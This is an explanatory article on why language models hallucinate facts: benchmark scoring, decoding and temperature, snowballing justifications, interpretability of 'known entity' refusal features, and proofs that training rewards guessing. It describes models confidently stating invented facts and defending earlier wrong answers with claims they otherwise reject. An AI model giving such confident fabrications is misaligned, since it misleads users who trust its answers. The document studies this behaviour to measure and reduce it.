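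**Grader errors.** Most of these tests now use a language model to grade the answers, and the grading instructions can be inconsistent. The prompt printed in *AA-Omniscience* requires a number to match the reference answer to the last significant figure, but gives an example in which 1.75 meters is correct when the reference is 1.73. Grading is harder when the judge has to read sources. Fan and colleagues had two people label more than 120 claims, and the two agreed 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The automated judge matched their consensus 87.9% of the time. Random grading errors pull every score toward 50%, which makes the difference between two scores look smaller than it is. Systematic errors can make that difference look smaller or larger.

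If the correct answer has changed since the test was written, a model with search finds the current answer and loses the point, while a model without search repeats the old answer and gets credit. Subtracting the second model's score from the first's then makes search look harmful on questions where it worked. Natural Questions is vulnerable to this because it includes questions such as one about "last year's" basketball title. Newer tests are designed to avoid the problem by asking about things that don't change, or by including a year or version number in the question.

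### The main tests

TriviaQA and Natural Questions are the older tests. Both came with documents, and researchers make them closed-book by leaving the documents out. In the early experiments, an abstention scored no higher than a wrong answer.

SimpleQA's creators accepted only questions with a single answer that should not change over time. Because its grader separates wrong answers from abstentions, later researchers could also use it with stated penalties for errors and with stated confidence. Scores have little room to rise when it is used as an open-book test. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search, and the ceiling is around 97% because an estimated 3% of the benchmark's items are faulty. It remains harder without tools, as the 2025 results on SimpleQA Verified showed.

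Google DeepMind's FACTS suite also has a closed-book part, scored separately from tasks where the model can search or read a supplied document. A combined factuality score could rise because of better recall, searching or reading, and the closed-book baseline is meant to remove that ambiguity.

AA-Omniscience differs from these tests mainly in its subject matter and scoring. Its questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One question is about the type of error JavaScript produces when a program tries to delete a certain kind of property, and another is about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. A system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions using facts from authoritative sources, then removed or revised those that were ambiguous or depended on one particular text. The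 researchers also tried the questions on models from several companies and used the results to keep the set difficult.

Because of that last step, a question that all the leading models answer correctly is unlikely to stay in the test. The scores therefore describe a model's behavior on questions that only an expert would be likely to answer, and don't estimate how often it errs on the questions people ordinarily ask.

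The grader adds a fourth outcome, partially correct, to the three that SimpleQA uses. For the coal question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is wrong. Each model answers the full set once. That seems to be enough, because the scores hardly changed when the researchers repeated the test ten times on a sample of models.

### Four measures of the same answers

Let c be the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly and w the percentage that it answers wrongly. The remaining 100 − c − w are abstentions and partially correct answers. Four common measures follow:

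accuracy = c

net score = c − w

hallucination rate = w ÷ (100 − c)

error rate among attempted answers = w ÷ (c + w)

(The last formula leaves out partially correct answers, which usually makes little difference.)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A model scores 0 if it is right as often as it is wrong, or if it abstains on every question. A score of 0 would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original results. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, so a guess raises the expected net score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. *AA-Omniscience* discusses halving the penalty for wrong answers, and a model that answered every question with 50% accuracy would then score 25.

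On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning setting, with the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The other figures follow from these two:

- It answered 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrongly.
- It failed to give a fully correct answer to 100 − 79 = 21% of them.
- Its hallucination rate was 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%.
- Its error rate among attempted answers was 12 ÷ (79 + 12), or about 13%.

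Both published figures are rounded to whole numbers, and the denominator of the hallucination rate is only 21, so the true rate could lie anywhere from about 51% to 63%. As accuracy rises, the rate is calculated from fewer questions.

Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Carbon was not among the top three by net score, and the third-highest score was 64, so its own was at most 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, its net score is c − 0.04 × (100 − c), where c is its accuracy in percent, so its accuracy was no more than about 66%. The table below assumes 60% for illustration. It also includes Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest hallucination rate on the original version of the test, in 2025.

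| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Net score | Hallucination rate | Errors among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1), if 60% correct | 60% | 1.6% | 38.4% | 58.4 | 4% | 2.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (v1) | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% | 58% |

Carbon's 4% hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right. If its accuracy is 60%, it answered about 1.6% of all questions wrongly, and about 2.6% of the answers it gave were wrong. Reading the rate as a share of all questions would misrepresent Fable 5.2 far more, because its rate is above 50% but it gave wrong answers to 12% of the questions, which were deliberately difficult.

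With Haiku, the misreading understates how often its answers were wrong. Its hallucination rate of 26% was the lowest of any model at the time, yet more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. It abstained on most questions and knew the answers to very few, so even a modest number of wrong guesses outnumbered its correct answers. The error rate among attempted answers is the relevant measure for deciding whether to believe an answer that a model has just given. The hallucination rate describes what the model tends to do when it can't produce the right answer.

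That tendency depends on the kind of question, too. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to give false answers on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave some trace in the training text, enough to make a guess worthwhile, while invented items leave none. If that's right, a test using invented names would give lower hallucination rates than AA-Omniscience does for the same models.

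Whether Fable 5.2 or Carbon did better depends on how one weighs errors against abstentions. Fable 5.2 has the higher net score, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines the results differently in the company's overall index of model capability. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and gives 5% to the share of missed questions on which the model did not give a wrong answer. Fable 5.2 earns 7.9 points for accuracy and about 2.1 for the second measure, or 10.0 in all. Carbon would earn 6.0 and 4.8, or 10.8, if its accuracy were 60%, and would overtake Fable 5.2 at any accuracy above about 52%. A model that abstained on every question would earn 5 of the 15 possible points.

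Artificial Analysis labels Fable 5.2's entry "default fallback", which probably refers to an arrangement that *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes for an earlier version of the model. Classifiers screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI engineering. Flagged prompts either went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, or got a refusal. AA-Omniscience includes health, science and software questions, so some of Fable 5.2's answers may have come from another model. If so, the 79% is the score of the product with its safeguards, and the underlying model might score somewhat higher.

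### What has changed since November 2025

When *AA-Omniscience* was launched in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. It therefore answered about 49% of the questions wrongly and had a net score of about −10. The leaders have improved quickly since then:

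| | November 2025 (v1) | April 2026 (v1) | Late 2026 (v1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest net score | 4.8, Claude 4.1 Opus | 33, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Highest accuracy | 39%, Grok 4 and GPT-5 | 57%, GPT-5.5 | 79%, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Lowest hallucination rate | 26%, Claude 4.5 Haiku | 17%, Grok 4.20 | 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon |

The April figures, from *AA-Omniscience*, are directly comparable with those from the launch, but the late-2026 figures aren't, because Artificial Analysis cut the test to 3,000 questions for version 1.1 and changed the grading model. It removed questions that models had mostly mastered, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on version 1, so the table probably understates the progress since April.

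The two kinds of improvement have largely happened in different models. Claude 4.1 Opus, which led on net score in 2025, answered 36% of the questions correctly and 31% wrongly, for a hallucination rate of 48%. Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers, 12%, but its hallucination rate is, if anything, higher. It leads because it knows more, which leaves fewer questions it can get wrong. *Behold Mythos!* reports that its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, also came first on accuracy but 15th on avoiding hallucinations. Carbon's low hallucination rate comes from withholding answers. The tests can't show whether it withholds only answers that would have been wrong, because withheld answers aren't graded.

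Developers also report closed-book results in system cards, the documents in which they describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often on factual questions than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. (Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse.)

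The number of correct answers rose while the net score fell slightly, so the number of wrong answers must have risen slightly more. The additional answers, taken together, were therefore right a little less than half the time. On a test that counts only correct answers, Mythos 5.1 would look more knowledgeable even if it had learned nothing new and was only more willing to guess.

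## How decoding produces a fluent answer when the fact is missing

A language model that lacks a fact still computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Those probabilities add up to 1 for any question, so the program generating the answer always has a next token to choose and writes one.

### From scores to words

At each step of the generation loop, the model gives every token a score, which can be any number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and a decoding rule picks one token to add to the text. The loop ends when the rule picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

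Softmax gives token i the probability

p(i) = exp(z(i) ÷ T) ÷ [exp(z(1) ÷ T) + exp(z(2) ÷ T) + … + exp(z(V) ÷ T)]

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and T is the temperature, a positive number that the user or developer sets. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so they would stay the same if every score fell by 10. A model therefore can't show that it lacks a fact by giving every token a low score. It can spread the probability over many candidates or make the words "I don't know" probable, but those words compete for probability with the wrong answers, as any other text does.

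Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Plain sampling occasionally picks a very unlikely token, so many systems exclude the least probable tokens first. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold p.

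Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the pick. Suppose that a model has to name the month in which a singer was born, and that at temperature 1 it gives March a probability of 12% and each of the other eleven months 8%. The formula then yields:

| Temperature | March | Each other month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 12% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 7.5% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 1.5% |
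| 0 (greedy decoding, by convention) | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 0.1 the program writes "March" five times out of six, but lowering the temperature has added no information about the singer. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that temperature "does not change what the model knows". None of the numbers in the table depends on her actual birth month.

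### A confident sentence around an uncertain date

Take an invented answer of twelve tokens, leaving out the full stop: "To answer your question, the singer was born on March 14". The first ten tokens, counting the comma, are routine, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.95. It gives the month 0.12 and the day 0.05. As for any text, the probabilities multiply:

- The ten routine tokens together: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60
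- The date: 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.006
- The whole sentence: 0.60 × 0.006 ≈ 0.0036
- The average probability per token (the geometric mean): 0.0036^(1/12) ≈ 0.63

The model gives this date 6 chances in 1,000, about twice what a blind pick from the calendar would deserve. Yet the average token has a probability of 0.63, because ten easy tokens outweigh two hard ones. A longer preamble would raise the average further and leave the date as doubtful as before. (Researchers often report the inverse of this average, called perplexity, which here is 1.6. The title of one paper on the measure is *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026).)

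Now suppose that the model does know the date, and also gives the month and the day a probability of 0.95 each. The date then has a probability of 0.90. The sentence is the same, so a reader who sees only the text cannot tell the two cases apart. It is fluent because training has made the model good at predicting the routine tokens, and it reads just as smoothly whichever date follows them.

Greedy decoding may not produce the model's most probable answer. If the model gave December a probability of 0.08, and the 25th a probability of 0.20 after December, then December 25 would have a probability of 0.016, well over twice that of March 14. Greedy decoding would still write "March", because it chooses the month before considering any day. Beam search, which keeps several partial answers and compares them later, could find the December date, which is more probable under the model but quite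 possibly also wrong.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author. They told it to respond with the day and month only if it knew. This condition had no visible effect in three attempts through the DeepSeek app in May 2025, when the model answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three answers follow the requested format, but none is in autumn, when his birthday falls.

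A model with 95% of its probability on one date would produce three different dates in fewer than 1 in 100 such trials, so researchers also use repeated sampling to measure confidence. Someone who had asked only once would have seen a single date and missed the disagreement.

The invention gets more elaborate in longer answers. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. GPT-4o gave a title about boosting and online algorithms, dated 2002. DeepSeek's R1 model gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005, and Llama 4 Scout gave a thesis on learning and playing games, from MIT in 2007. All three are believable for a machine learning researcher, but none has the right title or year.

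Kalai and colleagues attribute invented facts to how training fits a model to text and then rewards guesses, rather than to the word-by-word procedure. They point out that people also produce one word at a time, and that any set of probabilities for whole texts implies a set of probabilities for each next word. Although a model that has written "was born on" more or less has to continue with a date, a system that produced entire sentences at once, with the same probabilities, would invent dates just as often. They seem right about the source of the errors, though decoding still determines which wrong date appears and whether the same one comes up again.

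### What temperature 0 fixes and what it leaves

Temperature 0 removes the variation between attempts, apart from small irregularities in the computation. In the Kalai case, it would presumably have produced the same date all three times. BERT-large gave Rome and Florence about 17% each as the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, with Rome narrowly ahead. Greedy decoding would answer Rome every time, while sampling would name Florence, the correct city, about one time in six.

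On any single question, sampling at temperature 1 has an expected accuracy equal to the probability of the right answer. Picking the most probable answer scores 100% if that answer is right and 0% otherwise. Sampling therefore loses ten percentage points when the right answer has a probability of 0.9, but gains seventeen when the right answer ranks second with a probability of 0.17. Greedy decoding is more accurate overall if the model's first choices are right often enough, which they usually are on questions it answers reasonably well.

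Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, measured the difference on five models with between 126 million and 530 billion parameters. The models were base models that continued a given sentence, so this was not question answering. The measure was the share of names in each continuation that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, the largest model had an error rate of 33.3%, and greedy decoding lowered it to 20.9%. For the smallest model the rates were 63.7% and 48.6%. (A true name that the article happens to omit counts as an error, so the levels are probably too high.)

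Roughly two-thirds of the largest model's errors remained when Lee and colleagues removed all randomness by using greedy decoding. Greedy decoding could also cause repetition. Given a sentence about the symptoms of lung cancer, the 530-billion-parameter model wrote a sentence with the American Cancer Society's estimate of new cases, then repeated it until it reached its length limit.

Sampling at moderate temperatures hurts newer models much less. In *MemoReason* (2026), OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, scored 69.7% on factual questions at temperature 0 and 69.4% at 0.5. Those questions came with supporting text, so the result is only indirect evidence about recall from memory. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) cites earlier findings that higher temperatures typically produce more hallucinated answers, and above a certain point some models break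 down altogether.

### When sampling spoils an answer that is usually right

The risk of a damaging error grows with the length of an answer. If each token has a 1% chance of being one, a text of 100 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* analyzes a simple case in which a model copies a string of bits, and a higher temperature makes it more likely to flip a bit at random. Sampling behaves like greedy decoding only while the error rate per token, multiplied by the length, stays far below 1.

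*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 24, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, measures how consistently models answer questions they are able to answer. It has 544 elementary prompts in families of four close variants. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. The five best models got 96–98% of the prompts right on a single try, and over repeated tries they found the right answers at least once for every family. When every rerun and every variant had to be right, they passed 85.8% of the families on average. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the best of them. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

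Part of such a gap is arithmetic. If a model is right on 97% of tries and its errors are independent, it gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. A user who gets one correct answer has therefore learned less about the next attempt than it might seem.

The exam doesn't test factual recall, and its figures don't carry over directly for three reasons. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. The strict measure mixes reruns of the same prompt with changes to the prompt, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sampling. Kelly and colleagues also kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, which selects for inconsistency. The finding that a model may fail a question it can answer, even one a child could manage, does carry over.

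### Decoding remedies

If randomness harms facts and greedy decoding harms the prose, an obvious remedy is to use randomness only where it is harmless. Lee and colleagues reasoned that the beginning of a sentence can go almost anywhere without being false. Their example is "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister", which a model made up. Nothing in the first four words is wrong, and the invention comes after "is". Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore narrows the nucleus as a sentence proceeds. For the t-th token of a sentence, the threshold is

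p(t) = max{ω, p × λ^(t−1)}

where p is the starting threshold, λ is a decay factor below 1, and ω is a floor that keeps the rule from turning into greedy decoding. The threshold returns to p at the start of each new sentence.

With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.31 by the eleventh token, which is the month in the invented sentence about the singer. The narrowed nucleus keeps four of the twelve months as candidates, compared with eleven under ordinary nucleus sampling at 0.9. This raises the chance of picking March from about one in eight to one in three, but the correct month may well be among the eight excluded.

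These are the results for the model with 1.3 billion parameters, on prompts that were themselves true:

| Decoding rule | Names not in the article | Repetition at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus sampling (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) | 42.1% | 7.1% |
| Greedy decoding | 39.9% | 33.1% |

The method recovers most of the accuracy of greedy decoding with far less repetition, but it isn't noticeably more accurate at any setting. The strictest setting Lee and colleagues tried had an error rate of 39.3%, with repetition at 16.1%.

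Further training reduced errors more than the decoding rule did. Lee and colleagues trained the same model on Wikipedia with the page title in front of every sentence, so that sentences with "he" or "she" also contained a name, and computed the training loss only on the later half of each sentence. With factual-nucleus sampling used both before and after this training, the error rate fell from 42.1% to 23.6%. Training on Wikipedia without these two changes hardly helped.

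The method relies on facts coming late in a sentence, but a short answer to a closed-book question often begins with the fact. If DeepSeek-V3 had used it to generate "03-07", it would have sampled the first token from the widest nucleus the rule allows.

More recent tests suggest that cutting off the tail protects models from a breakdown but otherwise does little. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) tested 13 models at several temperatures, and compared greedy decoding, plain sampling and six rules that cut off the tail on ten of them. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six fragile models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, while the other seven, more robust models lost at most 10. Every rule helped the fragile models at 1.3. For the robust models, no rule improved on plain sampling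 at 0.7 or 1.0, on either MMLU-Pro or a set of school mathematics problems.

This is roughly what one would expect from the mechanism. Discarding improbable tokens can prevent chance errors, such as a stray word that spoils a correct answer, but it uses no information about which of the remaining tokens is true.

### When the wrong fact is the probable one

When a fact is missing, a model can also put most of its probability on one wrong answer, rather than spreading it across many dates or cities as in the earlier cases. GPT-2 named California as the largest US state by land mass and gave that answer a probability of 59%. A strong association had taken the place of the right fact, and a lower temperature would only have made California more likely.

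*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains such errors through learned associations. Each word or phrase in the prompt favors the outputs that have often followed it in training, and the model produces the output with the strongest combined association. For instance, the words "Lion King" favor "Elton John", who wrote songs for the film. If the question is about another musician connected with the film, the model can give his name instead of the correct one.

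Lee and colleagues found the same kind of error when they read through their largest model's mistakes under greedy decoding. The model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks. Forman writes similar novels for young adults. They traced both this mix-up and inventions like Witwer's father to names that occur in similar contexts in different parts of the training text.

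*Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that low temperatures reinforce an association whether or not it is true, because they concentrate probability on the dominant candidates. Someone who lowers the temperature to get "just the facts" will get the model's strongest associations, which are often true. When they are false, the model gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked.

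### Early errors that later text defends

As it generates text, a language model treats its own earlier tokens as input, just like the user's question. Once it has given a singer's birthday as "March 14", it will almost certainly answer "Pisces" if asked for the singer's star sign. Pisces follows correctly from March 14, but the model drew that date from a nearly flat distribution, and nothing in the text marks it as a guess.

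Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether this leads models to make claims they would otherwise recognize as false. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a given number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. They asked ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 these questions without solved examples, using greedy decoding.

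GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 95.7% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98.4% of the time, before giving an explanation. When asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 said no and gave the factors 13 and 745, which multiply to 9,685. When asked whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, it said yes and named John P. Hale.

Zhang and colleagues then asked each model, in a new conversation, about the false claim in each of its explanations. GPT-4 now replied that Hale had gone to Bowdoin. It rejected 87% of its own false claims, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. So the models had the information to avoid most of those claims, but made them to support an answer they had already given. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing.

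"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" attributes a model's false justifications of its own wrong answers to two conditions. The model commits to an answer in its first token, and the question takes more steps to work out than a transformer can carry out in the single pass that produces that token. The first token is therefore partly a guess. Since training favors coherent continuations, the model is more likely to defend the guess than to retract it.

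The size of the effect depends partly on the choice of questions. Every question within a set had the same correct answer, "yes" for the primes and "no" for the senators and the flights. GPT-4's average accuracy was 16.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it evidently leaned toward the wrong answer in all three sets and would have scored higher on questions with mixed answers. The right answer to the follow-up questions was also nearly always "no". Only the senators set tests closed-book knowledge of facts, because the prompt listed the flights and primality is a matter of calculation.

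Setting the decoding temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 left error rates about as high. Zhang and colleagues argue that top-k and nucleus sampling could only make the problem worse, because they narrow the choice of first token and so make an immediate "Yes" or "No" even more likely. Beam search might help in principle, if some of the partial answers it keeps have not yet stated a yes or no, but OpenAI's interface did not offer it.

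The models made fewer errors when they reasoned before answering. With "Let's think step by step" after the question, they answered every senator question correctly, and errors fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. In the cases that GPT-4 still got wrong, an early mistake in the reasoning usually led to more false statements there. In one example, ChatGPT counted three flights out of a city that had two, then invented the third.

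Newer models have replaced those of 2023, and many now reason before they answer, so their first word no longer commits them to an answer. Each answer still depends on the text before it. In the 2026 experiments on reasoning and recall, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right less often when its reasoning contained a false fact, even among attempts at the same question.

### What can stop an invented answer

Assistants sometimes say they don't know, so something must make those words more probable than a made-up date. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for it inside the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few components drawn from a large dictionary. Each component, or feature, is a direction in the model's vector space, and researchers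 can often tell what it responds to from the texts that activate it.

They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature they calculated

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

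and the reverse for features of unknown entities. Some features separated the two groups almost perfectly, and did so for all four types of entity. One responded to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The best of them sat in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, which is also where a subject's vector fills up with associations during successful recall.

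To see whether these features affect the answer, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the model's vectors by hand:

x(new) = x + α · d

Here x is the vector at the name and the tokens that end the user's turn, d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. With the "unknown" feature added, the 2-billion-parameter assistant declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities and also declined one about a famous basketball player. Altering the weights so that the model could no longer produce the "unknown" direction sharply reduced refusals. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but with the "known" feature added, it made up an answer.

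The features also affect recall. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced later layers' attention to the name, and with it their ability to extract facts about the entity. Adding the "known" feature increased that attention.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features with a tool trained on the base model, yet the same features controlled refusals in the post-trained model. Post-training therefore seems to have linked refusals to a familiarity signal that the base model already had.

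The experiment is convincing evidence that these directions can cause a refusal, but weaker evidence of how much they matter in ordinary use. The added vector was about twice as long as the model's own vector at that point, which is a large intervention, though random features of the same strength were added for comparison. Adding the "known" feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly overall, so the clear effect for Wilson Brown is not typical. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. One or two lucky guesses could also put an entity in the wrong group.

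Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps by which the model arrives at its outputs. According to the company's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the model declines to answer questions by default and answers only if something inhibits that default. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* reports that a question about something the model knows activates a group of features that switch off the "can't answer" circuit.

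IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test in which researchers asked Claude about a fictional person, Michael Batkin. Claude at first declined to answer, but when the researchers injected signals of familiarity, it began to make up answers.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. The method traces a substitute model, built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret, which reproduces the original imperfectly and takes its attention patterns as given. They therefore call their examples "existence proofs", evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. The interventions are stronger evidence than the traced diagrams because they change what the original model writes. It is unknown whether the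 much larger models of late 2026 contain the same circuit.

This arrangement can fail because a model may recognize a name without knowing the fact in question. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the fact the user wants. Decoding then proceeds with whatever the distribution holds. On this account, half-known names should be the most prone to false answers. That fits the behavior of other models on HALLUHARD's short questions, where they abstained more on invented items and gave more false answers about obscure real ones. Kalai's birthday may be a similar case, since his name appears on many papers but few pages give his birthday, though nobody has traced what happened inside DeepSeek-V3.

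A model can also recognize a name but associate a false fact with it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up that extended the work beyond English, found that the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai in Arabic. Steering still worked on this false fact. The follow-up also found features for known entities spread over layers 4 to 10 rather than concentrated in a single layer.

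Asking the model whether it knows the entity doesn't solve the problem. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player or song, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones, and adding the "known" feature strengthened that leaning only slightly.

In an earlier Gemma assistant with 2 billion parameters, one feature relates more to the answer than to the name. It was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, and in ordinary text it responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation" and "was not disclosed". Given one question the model answered correctly and one it got wrong, the feature's activity would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The test included only questions the model had answered rather than declined, so the signal was present in many of the wrong answers but was not enough to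 prevent them.

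## Why training leaves models inclined to guess

A base model that has never come across someone's birthday will usually write a date anyway, and assistants still do this often enough to matter. Two papers trace the habit to training. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that fits its training text well must invent certain kinds of facts, at a rate one can estimate from the text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the proof to models that answer questions and may abstain. They also argued that later stages of development preserve the habit, because most tests of language models give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, zero. (Their paper is the *Nature* version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint with Kalai's birthday.)

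### Good prediction produces false sentences

Kalai and Vempala use the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews were good. "Sandwich" and "salad" are both excellent predictions after "tuna". People often write sentences like the example, so a model that predicts text well has to give them a fair amount of probability. But if the model generates such a sentence itself, with a name, a place and a day, the sentence is almost certainly false, because vastly more plausible sentences of this kind are false than true.

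The 2026 paper makes this precise by comparing two tasks, writing a text and judging whether a text is valid. It uses these quantities:

- **V** and **E** are the valid texts and the errors. Together they make up all plausible texts, and |V| and |E| are their numbers.
- **p** is the distribution of the training text. The proof assumes that it contains no errors, which favors the model.
- **p̂** is the model's own distribution after pretraining.
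- **err** is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.

The judging task works like this. Half the time, the examiner draws a text from the training distribution, and half the time picks an error at random. A classifier has to tell which it is. Any language model can serve as the classifier: it accepts a text as valid if p̂ gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Its share of mistakes is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem is

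err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term is δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. It is the absolute difference between how often the model generates a text from T and how often one is drawn from the training distribution.

The proof counts the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately.

1. **It accepts an error.** Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging task, but the model generates an accepted one with a probability above 1/|E|. So the model generates these errors at least twice as often as they cause mistakes in judging.
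2. **It rejects a valid text.** Valid texts make up half of the task, so twice this kind of mistake equals the share of training text that falls outside T. The model's own probability outside T is the same to within δ. At most |V|/|E| of it can belong to valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remainder belongs to errors.

Adding the two parts gives the bound.

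A birthday shows how the terms behave. Take one person, 364 wrong dates, and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose that the training distribution always gives the right date. These are four possible models:

| What the model writes | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 365 dates, with equal probability | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
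| The right date 95% of the time, otherwise a random wrong one | 0 | 5% | none | 5% |
| Always "I don't know" | 50% | 100% | none | 0 |
| Always the same wrong date | 50.1% | 100% | none | 100% |

("None" means that the formula gives a negative number.) The first model can't tell the right date from the others, and the bound is within a fraction of a point of its true error rate. The third can't either, but it makes no errors. It constantly writes something that the training text doesn't contain, which makes δ so large that the bound doesn't rule out an error rate of zero. The fourth model has an equally large δ and is always wrong, so a poor match with the training text allows a model to avoid errors but doesn't ensure that it will.

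Pretraining pushes δ toward zero. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every text in T by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so they add up to 1. At s = 1, the derivative of the training loss with respect to s is p̂(T) − p(T), whose size is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s would therefore lower the loss. This holds for any model flexible enough to make roughly that adjustment, which large neural networks presumably are.

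### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Kalai and colleagues call a model calibrated when its δ is small, meaning that its output matches a body of text. More usually, calibration means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The title "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" refers only to the first sense.

A model doesn't have to invent answers for its confidence to be accurate. For example, an assistant could answer whenever it is at least 90% likely to be right, report that probability accurately, and otherwise say "I don't know". Its δ would be large, though, because the training text gives dates at points where the assistant abstains.

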